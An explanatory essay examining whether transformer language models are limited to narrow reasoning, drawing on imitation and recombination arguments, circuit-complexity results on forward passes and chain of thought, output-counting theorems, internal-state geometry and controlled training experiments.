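### Learning from people who had new ideas

The machine-learning researcher François Fleuret disagrees with a common argument for the narrowness claim, that a model trained to imitate text has no reason to produce an idea the text does not contain. He argues that the model learns the distribution of text written by people who had new ideas. If the training data included a mathematician's notebooks up to the day before a discovery, a model that gave the next page the same probability as the mathematician's own thinking did would have some chance of making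 the discovery itself.

The mathematics of pretraining supports this up to a point. Let q be the distribution that human texts come from, and p the distribution that the model has learned. On fresh text, the model's average error is

H(q) + D(q, p),

where H(q) is the unpredictability of human writing itself and D(q, p) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. D is zero only when p = q. The texts in the training set are just a sample from q, and a model that merely memorised them would do badly on fresh text. A perfect model would also have to give the right probability to things that people could have written but never did. The author of *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* makes the same point by paraphrasing Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI: to predict text fully, a model has to understand the processes that created it, and these include human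 minds.

But no model is perfect, and the remaining error may fall where it matters most. Suppose one passage in a million contains a truly new idea, and the model gives such passages a thousandth of their true probability. This raises its average error by less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit per passage, so training would do little to correct it. A model could therefore match human writing very closely on average and still give almost no probability to the most important ideas. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, describes language models as something like a high-level autocomplete for "conventional next steps" in science, as one would expect from a model with this fault. A comment on *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal* describes the problem geometrically, noting that even within the hull of the training data, some areas are dense with examples and others nearly empty.

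Most writers publish their conclusions and leave out the steps that led to them. One commenter on the 2024 follow-up thought that even textbooks leave too many steps implicit for a model to learn deliberate reasoning from them. Another replied that the missing steps are still part of the hidden structure that generated the text, so a stronger model might recover them. Both could be right, since a pattern can be present in the data and still be very hard to learn.

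Fleuret's argument shows that imitation does not rule out new ideas, but not that they will be frequent enough to be useful. In the example above, the model would produce a new idea about once in a billion passages, and somebody would still have to recognise it, as with Move 37. A prompt that describes an open problem makes new ideas more likely by excluding most ordinary text, and reinforcement learning may make them more likely still by rewarding rare attempts that work. New ideas are easiest to recognise and reward where answers can be checked automatically, which leads back to the training-limit view.

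### New ideas out of old steps

Those who think no limit matters usually add that people also work by recombination. Jon Udell, quoted in Willison (2024), wrote that most creative acts are new combinations of known ideas and methods. Aschieri, in *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?*, observes that solving a problem open for decades takes some originality even when the methods are known, and that many mathematicians have built successful careers on adapting and combining known methods.

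The record up to the summer of 2026 fits this description. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* sorts the AI results in mathematics into counterexamples and new applications of existing techniques that experts either did not know or did not think to use. Gowers likewise found that nearly all the most famous results were counterexamples, though he stressed that the models can also prove difficult statements.

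Sceptics describe the models in almost the same way. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, calls them a new form of information retrieval and a "cultural technology", like writing or printing, that gives people access to what others have learned. Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, compare human knowledge to a mansion, where a mathematician can reach new ideas by combining insights from distant wings. They think that chain of thought lets a model combine such insights too.

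Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, applies this to a result in fluid dynamics that Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge announced in September. They showed that an idealised fluid under an outside force can develop a singularity in finite time. Buckmaster gave considerable credit to earlier ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which Guillen takes as support for the view that the models are a channel for accumulated human work. This support is weak, because mathematicians also credit their predecessors when they work without AI.

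Recombining a small stock of steps need not confine a model in principle, because what it can reach also depends on how the steps combine. The title of *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* alludes to linear algebra, where the span of a set of arrows is everything you can make by stretching and adding them. Arrows that lie flat on a table never add up to one that points upwards. In logic, by contrast, the single operation NAND, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1, is enough to build every yes-or-no function of any number of bits. Steps of reasoning are more like NAND, because the output of one can be the input of the next, and theorists have shown that transformers with a long enough chain of thought can in principle carry out any computation.

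The harder objection is that recombining existing ideas may not produce new concepts. *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* lists inventions that would surprise its author, such as quantum mechanics from an AI trained to fit classical physics to data, hyperbolic geometry from one trained to prove Euclidean theorems, and cubism from one trained only on photographs and naturalistic art. This challenge is fairer than a vague demand for creativity because a single success would refute it.

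Hyperbolic geometry is a doubtful example, though. It replaces one of Euclid's axioms with a statement that contradicts it but uses Euclid's own vocabulary. In 1733 Giovanni Saccheri derived many of its theorems while trying to show that the replacement was absurd. The formal step was a recombination, but Saccheri did not see that the result deserved to be taken seriously. If hyperbolic geometry counts as a new concept, then some new concepts are recombinations of old ones, selected with good judgement.

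Concepts also shorten the search. If a proof needs 60 steps, each chosen from a stock of 100, there are 100^60, or 10^120, possible sequences. If somebody defines ten concepts that each pack six of the proof's steps into one, the proof becomes ten steps from a stock of 110, which leaves 110^10, or about 2.6 × 10^20, sequences. No mathematician or model searches blindly, but the difference shows how a proof that could be found in principle can be too hard to find in practice until someone comes up with the right definitions. The recombination argument is convincing for most scientific work but much less so for the rest, and Udell himself did not expect language models to produce the few ideas that are genuinely novel.

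### The model or the system

A model can define a new concept in its chain of thought, but the definition is lost when the text ends unless something stores it. This is one reason many people think we should judge the whole system, which includes the model, its tools, a memory and a way of checking its work. Duvenaud's remark about pen and paper supports this view, and so does the way people use the models. Shalizi and Farrell describe agents that combine mathematical ideas, check whether the result is valid with the proof checker Lean, and use the answer in what they write next.

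The program around a model can greatly affect how many problems it solves. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* reports that in 2024 the best language models alone solved 18% of ARC puzzles, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside an evolutionary program, which repeatedly selected and revised candidate solutions, solved 53.6%. The program did not change the model's weights, so limits of sampling seem to explain much of the gap.

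One objection is that the tools may be doing the reasoning. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that one straightforward reason for the success of the best models is that ordinary software often guides and verifies their output, as Lean does in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. A program that typed random symbols into a proof checker would eventually prove every provable theorem, but nobody would call that program a reasoner. So a system's success is little evidence that its model can reason unless we also know how many attempts the system needed.

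The number of attempts gives a rough measure of how much a checker contributes. If it picks the one valid proof out of a million finished attempts, it contributes about 20 bits of information, since 2^20 is about a million. A text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15,600 bits to specify. Much of that is grammar and notation, but the model still has to supply nearly all of the proof. A checker that comments on every step can contribute more, and a program written for one kind of puzzle may contain much of its programmer's understanding of that puzzle. The objection is therefore weak when the model uses a checker that only accepts or rejects proofs, but strong when it relies on elaborate software for a single task.

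Tools also depend on the model that uses them. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* noted in 2024 that AutoGPT and BabyAGI, early programs that ran language models in a loop, had been underwhelming, and that a model needs many forward passes to call a tool. The whole system, including its tools, is the right thing to judge when predicting how AI will affect science or employment, but not when assessing the narrowness claim, which is about transformers. The best evidence on that claim comes from results like the unit distance proof, which Bubeck attributes to the model's own chain of thought.

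### What would count against each view

If the limits come from training, then a new source of checkable problems in some field should lead to a large improvement in that field and smaller gains elsewhere. Two kinds of result would count against this view. One is a failure that persists through several generations of models even though developers train hard against it, which would suggest a limit of the architecture. The other is excellent work in a field with little training data and no easy way to score answers, which would mean the models had learned something more general than this view allows.

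The no-limit view makes the bolder predictions. Training in mathematics should improve reasoning in largely unrelated subjects, the gap between plain and disguised versions of a problem should close, and models should eventually introduce concepts that specialists adopt. It would count against this view if models kept solving famous problems for years using only methods from the existing literature. Its defenders could always reply that the next generation of models will succeed, so the predictions need dates. Litt comes close to giving one when he says he finds it hard to imagine the trend in mathematics continuing for another year but expects it to, which can be checked in September 2027.

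## What the architecture can compute

In a single forward pass, even a transformer with ideal weights can solve only problems that divide into a fixed number of rounds of parallel computation. With a long enough chain of thought, it can in principle run any algorithm.

### One forward pass

Theorists compare a forward pass with a circuit, a network of simple components called gates. Each gate takes bits as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it. Gates that don't depend on each other work at the same time, so depth measures how long the circuit takes to run, however many gates it has.

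The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with the same depth for inputs of every length. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. For example, these circuits can count the 1s among n bits with a depth that does not depend on n. One level of gates tests in parallel whether at least one bit is 1, at least two are, and so on up to n. (Majority gates can do these tests if some of their inputs are fixed.) The count is k if test k succeeds and test k + 1 fails, and the next levels check this for every k at once.

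*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes that the model stores each number with at most c log n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. This is enough to record a position in the text. Each attention head averages over all the tokens, weighted by their relevance, and majority gates can add up the n short numbers this requires at a fixed depth. The feedforward network works on each token separately. Its input has only about n^c possible values, so a circuit can hold a complete table of the results. If each layer takes 20 levels of gates, a model with 100 layers takes 2,000, regardless of the text's length.

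TC0 is large enough to include multiplication, division and sorting, so this theorem can't explain why the fine-tuned model at the University of Chicago failed to multiply four-digit numbers. The bound is also about as tight as possible. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), reports that transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if the lists of numbers inside them can grow with the input.

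Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. A transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once, which makes training on huge amounts of text practical, and they expect any equally parallel design to have similar limits. They also say the limit might help by reducing the number of procedures that training has to search through, though they have no evidence for this.

### Rearranging five objects

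The limit matters for tasks in which each step depends on the result of the one before. One such task starts with five objects in a row, ABCDE, and a list of n moves, and the goal is to give the final arrangement. Each move either swaps the first two objects or takes the first object to the end. Swapping first and then taking the first object to the end gives ACDEB, while the opposite order gives CBDEA, so it isn't enough to count how often each move occurs. The two moves can produce all 120 arrangements of the five objects.

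Anyone with a pencil can compose a list of permutations of five objects, but the task is probably not in TC0. The evidence comes from the class NC1, whose circuits use gates with at most two inputs and have depth that may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that any such circuit can be translated into a list of these permutations whose composition gives the circuit's answer. If TC0 circuits, whose depth is fixed, could compose every list, they could therefore compute everything that NC1 circuits can, and the two classes would be the same. Most theorists doubt that they are the same, but nobody has proved that they differ.

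A chain of thought makes the task easy. The model writes down the arrangement after every move, so each step needs only the last arrangement and the next move. With 120 arrangements and two possible moves, there are 240 combinations, or 14,400 if any of the 120 permutations can be the next move. One forward pass can look up the answer in a table of either size, and a list of 1,000 moves takes 1,000 steps.

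The theorem doesn't prevent real models from answering immediately either. A network can combine the first move with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, and then combine the results in pairs, instead of working from left to right. Each round halves the list, so 20 rounds are enough for a million moves. One layer could in principle do a round, with attention fetching the neighbouring result and the feedforward network looking up the combination. A model with several dozen layers would then have enough for any list that fits into a million-token context. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no single setting of the weights works for every length, but one can exist that works for every length people actually use. Merrill and Sabharwal note that all their negative results apply only to large enough inputs, so the TC0 limit doesn't explain why a model gets a list of 30 moves wrong.

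### How much each extra step adds

The power of a chain of thought depends on how its length grows with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write CoT(t) for the problems that some transformer can solve with t intermediate tokens, and TIME(t) for those that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they proved that

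TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The left half means that a transformer needs at most about one token for each step of the computer. The right half follows from the cost of attention. Each new token has to consult all the earlier ones, so producing t tokens after a prompt of n takes an ordinary computer roughly (n + t)² steps. A chain of thought can't do more than a computer could do in that time.

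| Length of the chain of thought | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every task that needs one reading and a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking the five objects, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
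| Unlimited | Everything that any algorithm can solve |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little to what a transformer can compute because there are few possible texts of that length. With a vocabulary of two tokens, only n texts have log₂ n tokens. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, find the one the model would have written, and use its answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of texts is about n^15.6, which is still a fixed power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal first proved a weaker limit, that this case takes at most logarithmic memory, but Kolaitis and Sengupta now place it within TC0.

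With a quadratic number of steps, a transformer can decide whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way streets, which it probably can't do in a single pass. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those that computers can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. P is the usual mathematical stand-in for "solvable in practice", so with long chains of thought the architecture can compute anything a practical algorithm can.

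The positive results depend on some idealisations. Attention has to spread evenly over the best-matching tokens and ignore all others, and the normalisation step, which rescales the numbers in each layer, has to differ slightly from the standard one. More importantly, a polynomial number of steps can still be very large. An algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a billion tokens for an input of 1,000 tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that running so many passes of a large model is likely to be impractical. The length of the chain of thought is therefore a practical limit, like the limits that time and money place on every computer.

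### Turing completeness and precision

A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any algorithm, given unlimited time and memory. To prove that transformers are Turing complete, theorists show how one can simulate a Turing machine. This machine has a small set of internal states and a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. At each step, the transformer outputs a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved.

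The transformer has no tape, so it must work out from these tokens which symbol is in the current cell. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, it adds up the moves to find the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol written then.

The middle step is difficult because attention produces averages rather than sums, so after i steps it gives the head's position divided by i. If the head is in cell 1 after one step and again after three, the averages are 1 and 1/3, and the network has to treat them as the same cell. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with the normalisation that transformers already contain. For a head in cell x after i steps, the network forms the list (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and rescales it to length 1. This cancels the i, so both visits to cell 1 give (½, ½, −½, −½). To compare two cells, the network multiplies the matching entries of their lists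 and adds the products. The total is exactly 1 if the cells are the same and less than 1 otherwise.

But for neighbouring cells x and x + 1, it is less than 1 by only about 1/(2x⁴), so telling them apart takes roughly 4 log₂ x bits. If the network rounds the total to the 11 significant bits of the common 16-bit format, it already can't tell cell 7 from cell 8. With the 24 significant bits of the 32-bit format, the same problem starts around cell 64. Telling a million cells apart would take about 80 bits.

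This is why the proofs let the precision grow with the length of the text, although the earliest ones assumed infinite precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a more recent proof that logarithmic precision is enough, even with the kind of attention real models use. Other constructions may need fewer bits. Real models have fixed precision and a finite context window, so they are not strictly Turing complete, and neither are laptops, because their memory is finite. Turing completeness means that the design does not exclude any kind of algorithm, but it does not establish how long a particular model can keep a computation going.

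### How many texts a transformer can output

A result from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 seems to contradict this. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) proved that every transformer can output only a finite number of different texts, even with unlimited context and computing time, so it cannot produce most texts. No other theorem comes as close to the literal claim that transformers are limited to a narrow part of possible reasoning.

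Their first theorem is a counting argument about prompts of a fixed length m. Suppose that the model represents each token of the prompt as a list of d numbers between −r and r, and that it can't distinguish numbers less than ε apart. There are then at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

prompts that it can tell apart. If the program always picks the most probable next token, each of them leads to one output. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n texts of length n, so there are not enough prompts for all of them once n is greater than C × m, where

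C = d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

Beyond this length, every further token divides the upper limit on the reachable share by V.

For the smallest model in the study, Pythia with 160 million weights, d is 768, r is about 64, ε is 2^(−10) and V is 50,304. This makes C about 836, so a one-token prompt can determine at most about 836 tokens of arbitrary text. For a five-token prompt, the limit is about 4,180. Among texts one token longer than the limit, fewer than one in 50,000 is reachable.

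To test this, Meyer and colleagues froze the weights of models with up to three billion parameters and searched for prompts that would make the models reproduce a given text exactly. Each prompt was one to five lists of numbers, which an optimiser could set to any values, including ones that matched no real word. For each prompt length, the search nearly always succeeded for texts up to a certain length, and the success rate fell quickly for longer texts. The text length at which half the attempts failed was almost exactly proportional to the prompt length.

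The fit to the predicted slope is looser. The paper's abstract gives a factor of less than ten between theory and measurement, but in its detailed comparison of seven models, the basic bound is 7.8 to 20.4 times the measured slope. For the small Pythia model the factor is 9.2, which means about 90 tokens per list instead of 836. A refined bound, which accounts for models using only part of the available space and for some tokens being easier to produce than others, is still 4.6 to 10.8 times the measured slope. This is a good result for a formula that uses only a few properties of a model, but the formula gives an upper limit, not a precise prediction.

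With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^m possible text prompts of m tokens, so a model that always picks the most probable next token can produce at most V^m different outputs from them. The same bound applies to any deterministic program, including a Turing machine, so it doesn't conflict with Turing completeness. A bound on the number of outputs also doesn't limit which problems a model can solve, since any yes-or-no problem needs only two outputs.

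Their second theorem covers prompts of any length and does conflict with Turing completeness, because a Turing machine can copy arbitrarily long texts and so has infinitely many outputs. The two results rest on different assumptions, since the Turing machine proofs let the precision grow, while Meyer and colleagues keep it fixed. Meyer and colleagues also assume that the model can't distinguish two prompts if the lists of numbers in them have nearly the same overall distribution. They admit that this assumption is not trivial and offer a weaker alternative, that deleting or duplicating a small share of the tokens doesn't change the model's output. The weaker assumption is often false for prompts of ordinary length, since deleting one "not" can reverse an answer. It is more plausible for extremely long prompts, in which a single token's share of the attention eventually becomes too small to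 have an effect.

For the small Pythia model, Meyer and colleagues' formula guarantees unreachable texts only at lengths above 10^4,159 tokens, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The true threshold could be much lower. To look for it, they train models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then test them on longer ones. Accuracy stays near 100% and then drops abruptly at a length that differs from model to model. They take this drop as a sign of the limit that their theorem predicts. But all the tests fit inside the models' context windows, so the drop comes far below the length that the formula gives. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to copy only strings not much longer than those they were trained on, which would be a limit of training.

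### Whether useful reasoning is out of reach

Nearly all possible texts are random strings of tokens, so nearly all the unreachable ones are too. Real writing is easier to reach. In experiments by Meyer and colleagues, prompts of the same length could make the model produce longer passages when the target was text from a book than when it was a random string. This is probably because the model can predict much of a book from the patterns of language it has learned, so the prompt only has to supply the rest.

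A mathematical proof has much more structure than a random string. The statement of a theorem, together with a search method, can determine a proof thousands of times longer. The same proof can also be written in many ways. If each of its 100 sentences has two acceptable wordings, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, versions, and the model needs to reach only one. A counting argument can't rule out that every version of some important proof is unreachable, but it gives no reason to expect this.

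The word "unreachable" also has a weaker meaning here than in everyday use. A text that is unreachable when the program always picks the most probable token can still appear when the program samples at random, though Meyer and colleagues point out that its probability can't exceed 50%. In their introduction, they go further and say that no prompt or inference strategy can produce such a text. That seems too strong, because ordinary sampling gives every token at least a small chance. A proof that appears in one attempt out of 1,000 would be unreachable by their definition, but a mathematician with a proof checker could find it in an afternoon.

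### Low-dimensional internal states

Other researchers look for narrowness inside the model. After each layer, the model's state at the latest token is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) tracked these points while models responded to general questions. In the later layers, the points lay close to surfaces that often had fewer than ten dimensions. A lack of space does not explain this, since the vectors that represent the words in the models' vocabulary used nearly all the available dimensions.

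Ma and colleagues found that low dimension alone did not reliably predict how well a model reasoned, which is a reason not to conclude from it that the models reason within a tiny part of the space they have. Some of the more compressed models did no better than the less compressed ones, and some did worse. The models' benchmark results closely matched only a score that also accounted for the amount of information in the states and the variety of the vocabulary.

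In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) compared Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on more than 25,000 chains of thought. For law, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation fell from 501 in the small model to 274 in the large one. For science it stayed at about 236, and for mathematics it was 501 in both. If fewer dimensions meant narrower reasoning, the larger model would have the narrower grasp of law, which is hard to believe. The figure 501 also appears three times, so it may have been the maximum the method could produce. If so, we could conclude little from the lack of change in mathematics. Anderson also used a method closer to that of Ma and colleagues and got about 20 to 25 dimensions, whereas they got fewer than ten, so the estimates depend a good deal on the method.

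Even a precise measurement of the dimension would not show whether the model's reasoning is narrow, because a space with few dimensions can still contain many states. Ten 16-bit numbers, for example, can be in 2^160, or about 10^48, different states. The model also works with more than the state at the latest token, since attention can read every earlier token in the text. In the extreme case of a Turing machine, the head needs only a handful of states to run any algorithm if the tape holds the program and data.

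In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, a transformer addresses its memory using lists of four numbers. These lists all lie on a single one-dimensional curve, which, with enough precision, has room for the addresses of any number of memory cells. A low dimension therefore doesn't limit how many questions a model can answer, though it may be informative about how the model organises its work on a given kind of question.

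### Limits that depend on unproved assumptions

A log-precision forward pass provably stays within TC0. But showing that it can't solve a particular problem also requires showing that the problem isn't in TC0, and this is mostly unproved. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even shown that TC0 is smaller than P. If the two were equal, a single pass could solve every problem in P, given the right weights and enough internal space.

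| What a transformer can't do in one forward pass for inputs of every size | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|
| Tell whether most of n bits are 1, if its precision is fixed | Proved |
| Compute the permanent of a matrix | Proved |
| Compose permutations of five objects | TC0 ≠ NC1, unproved |
| Find out whether a route exists in a network of one-way streets | TC0 ≠ NL, unproved (NL is a class between NC1 and P) |
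| Solve systems of linear equations exactly | TC0 ≠ P, unproved |

The limit in the first row may matter little in practice. A model with fixed precision can't find the majority of n bits for every n, but it may well do so for every n that fits into its context. The permanent of a matrix is defined like the determinant but with only plus signs. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the strictest version of TC0 doesn't contain it, and David Chiang has since shown that log-precision transformers can't compute anything outside that version, so they can't compute the permanent. This is hardly evidence of a weakness peculiar to transformers, because no fast method for computing the permanent is known.

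Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu showed a more relevant result without relying on any unproved assumption. For any fixed number of layers, there is a chain of functions that a language model can't apply one after another in a single pass unless its internal lists of numbers get much longer as the input grows. A small model can do it with a chain of thought. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite this result, among others, for the statement that a chain of thought makes transformers strictly more powerful.

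Another group of limits depended on an assumption about how hard 3-SAT is, which was refuted in October 2026. 3-SAT is a puzzle with n true-or-false variables. Each condition in the puzzle requires at least one of three statements about the variables to hold, and the solver must find out whether all the conditions can be met together. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. According to the strong version, SETH, no algorithm can do much better than 2^n on all puzzles with longer conditions. An AI system at OpenAI found an algorithm that refutes both, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The exponent in the algorithm's running time is at most proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which falls below cn for any c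 above zero once n is large enough. Anthropic's AI reached the same conclusion independently, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

Gupta et al. (2026) proved in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* that, if SETH holds, attention over n tokens takes close to n² time, even if the list of numbers for each token is extremely short. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) proves that faster replacements for attention can't do some tasks that transformers can, if a popular conjecture from the same field as SETH holds. Such proofs typically start from the problem of finding, among n lists of bits, two that never have a 1 in the same place, which takes nearly n² time if SETH holds.

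These lower bounds may still be true, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences, but an important argument for them has failed. Theorists also can't switch to the field's other two main hypotheses, about finding three numbers that add up to zero and about shortest paths in networks. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) refuted both in the same month.

None of this changes the range of a transformer's reasoning. The bounds from SETH concern how long a model takes to run, and a faster way to compute attention would produce the same answers in less time. The bound on rival designs even favoured the transformer. The limits of a single forward pass don't depend on ETH or SETH, so they still hold.

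The refutation does give some reason to be less sure of TC0 ≠ NC1, because researchers had relied on ETH for more than 25 years on much the same grounds: many people had looked for a counterexample without success. But little of practical importance would change if TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (its individual conditions), which no computer could store. So although the hypothesis is false, the new algorithm is no faster than trying everything on any puzzle that anyone will ever meet. The theorem about the five objects is weak evidence about real models for a similar reason. Even if TC0 and NC1 differ, a few dozen layers could be enough for every list that fits into the context.

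## What training finds in controlled experiments

To find out which procedures a model learns through training, researchers need to know what was in its training data, and outsiders don't know this for commercial models. A model may solve a puzzle because its training data included a close copy, or fail because the data included nothing like it. Many researchers therefore start from random weights and generate every training example themselves, so they can leave out exactly one kind of problem and test the model on it. However, these models are small and trained on only one artificial task. Other studies fine-tune a pretrained model on generated data, so researchers know only what was in the last stage of its training.

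### Multiplication and puzzles in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (2023), the best-known study of this kind, is now mostly of historical interest. Dziri, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on three tasks: about 1.8 million multiplications, 41,000 logic puzzles about which attributes belong to which house, and 142,000 short lists from which the model had to choose the numbers with the largest sum, no two of them adjacent. GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones, even when it was trained on written-out steps. For multiplication, they also continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, at a cost of $90,000, and saw no improvement on larger numbers.

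Their explanation was that the model matches pieces of a calculation to pieces it has seen. Pieces of the problems it got right did appear more often in the training data, but any learner makes fewer mistakes in steps it has practised more, so this is only limited support. Stronger evidence comes from multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, a problem size absent from the model's training. When its final answer was correct, at least one step was wrong 82.3% of the time.

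*Faith and Fate* took the models' failures as a sign of fundamental limits, though it also invited groups with more computing power to take the experiments further. The University of Chicago's later success with four-digit multiplication only partly answers this, because it doesn't show that the procedure extends to longer numbers, which was the harder test in the original study.

### A new combination of familiar steps

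In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights from scratch to transform strings of letters. Operation F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z. Operation F2 moves the first letter to the end. The model has to write the string after the first operation and then the final answer.

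When the instruction F1, F2 is applied to the string A P P L, F1 replaces A with N, each P with C and L with Y, giving the intermediate string N C C Y. F2 then moves the first letter to the end, giving C C Y N. In the opposite order, the intermediate string is P P L A, but the answer is still C C Y N, because F1 replaces each letter in place and F2 only reorders them.

On combinations they had trained on, the models were always right. On a combination missing from the training data, the results were stranger.

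| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, applying F1 twice should bring back A P P L. The model correctly writes N C C Y but then continues as if the second instruction were F2. In the third row, it performs the operations in the order it was trained on, and the answer is right only because the order makes no difference. Zhao and colleagues also tried an operation that reverses the string, which makes the order matter. Models trained on one order then got nothing right in the other.

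Even the 0.01% success rate is accidental. Both operations turn A N A N into N A N A, so the wrong one produces the right answer. This happens for 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

However, the training data allow a shortcut. In the first row's data, an F1 in first place is always followed by F2, so the rule "after F1, do F2" fits every example and the model never needs to read the second instruction. With only two operations, leaving out either repeated pair always has this effect. The experiment therefore shows that models learn a shortcut when the data permit one. It is much weaker evidence about models trained on many operations in many combinations, where the first instruction no longer determines the second. Further training with about 0.015% of examples of the missing kind quickly restored accuracy, which also fits this explanation.

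The results on length have a similar explanation. Models trained only on four-letter strings got 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters, and they added or dropped letters to make four. When every example has four letters, "move the first letter to fourth place" and "move it to the end" give the same result. Performance on other lengths improved when the researchers packed the training text so that its effective length varied.

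To test format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. Accuracy in the fine-tuned pretrained models fell from 100% to almost zero at a noise level of 30%. This test is the least informative because some changes remove letters that any solver would need.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a theorem, which says that, leaving out a term for the limited number of training examples,

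test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ.

Here B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution. If no test problem could have appeared in training, Δ is 1. The theorem then allows an error of 2B, twice the maximum, so it doesn't rule out any result. The evidence that models break down on such problems therefore comes entirely from the experiments.

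### Learning to search

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) did more to prevent shortcuts. Its models receive a list of one-way connections between points, a start and a goal, and must name the next point on a route to the goal. The difficulty of a problem depends on its lookahead, which is roughly the number of steps the model must search before it can distinguish the right direction from the wrong ones. The task is equivalent to finding a proof in a simple logic, where each connection is a statement such as "if Alice has fur, then Alice sheds".

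Researchers trained a six-layer model on 883 million examples of searches through networks of up to 41 points. When they drew the networks at random, the model reached 93% accuracy at a lookahead of four but only 26% at five, because random networks rarely require a long search. When they changed only the training data, so that every lookahead from 1 to 20 appeared equally often, a model of the same design was almost perfect across the whole range.

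Tracing which parts of the network affected the answer also showed what the successful model had learned. For each point, the model stores a set of other points found so far to be reachable from it. Each layer merges sets that overlap. If A's set contains B and B's set contains C, the next layer adds C to A's set. The sets can double in size at every layer, so this method is much like combining a list of moves in pairs, and in this case training found it.

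With this trick, a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 still scored 96% at 14, but only 67% at 16 and about 50% from 17 onwards. Six layers of doubling should in principle cover 64 steps, but the model often merged smaller sets than it could have, since its training never required larger ones.

Larger networks were also harder to learn. Fewer runs succeeded as the number of points grew towards 50, and models with 60.4 million weights were no more reliable than models with 0.9 million. Writing out a step-by-step search let a model with three layers learn the task, but this too became harder as the networks grew.

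### When no part of the problem gives a clue

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a reason why training fails to find some procedures that the architecture allows. In their main example, 2n points form either one ring or two rings of n points each. The model receives the links in random order and has to decide whether two given points are connected. In the single ring, the two points are always on opposite sides.

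Any n − 1 links look the same whether the points form one ring or two. For example, six links of a 14-point problem form a few fragments of chain, which give no information about whether there is one ring or two. Abbe and colleagues define the globality degree of a task as the smallest number of tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, carry a usable amount of information about the answer, meaning an amount that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n as n grows. For the rings, the degree is at least n.

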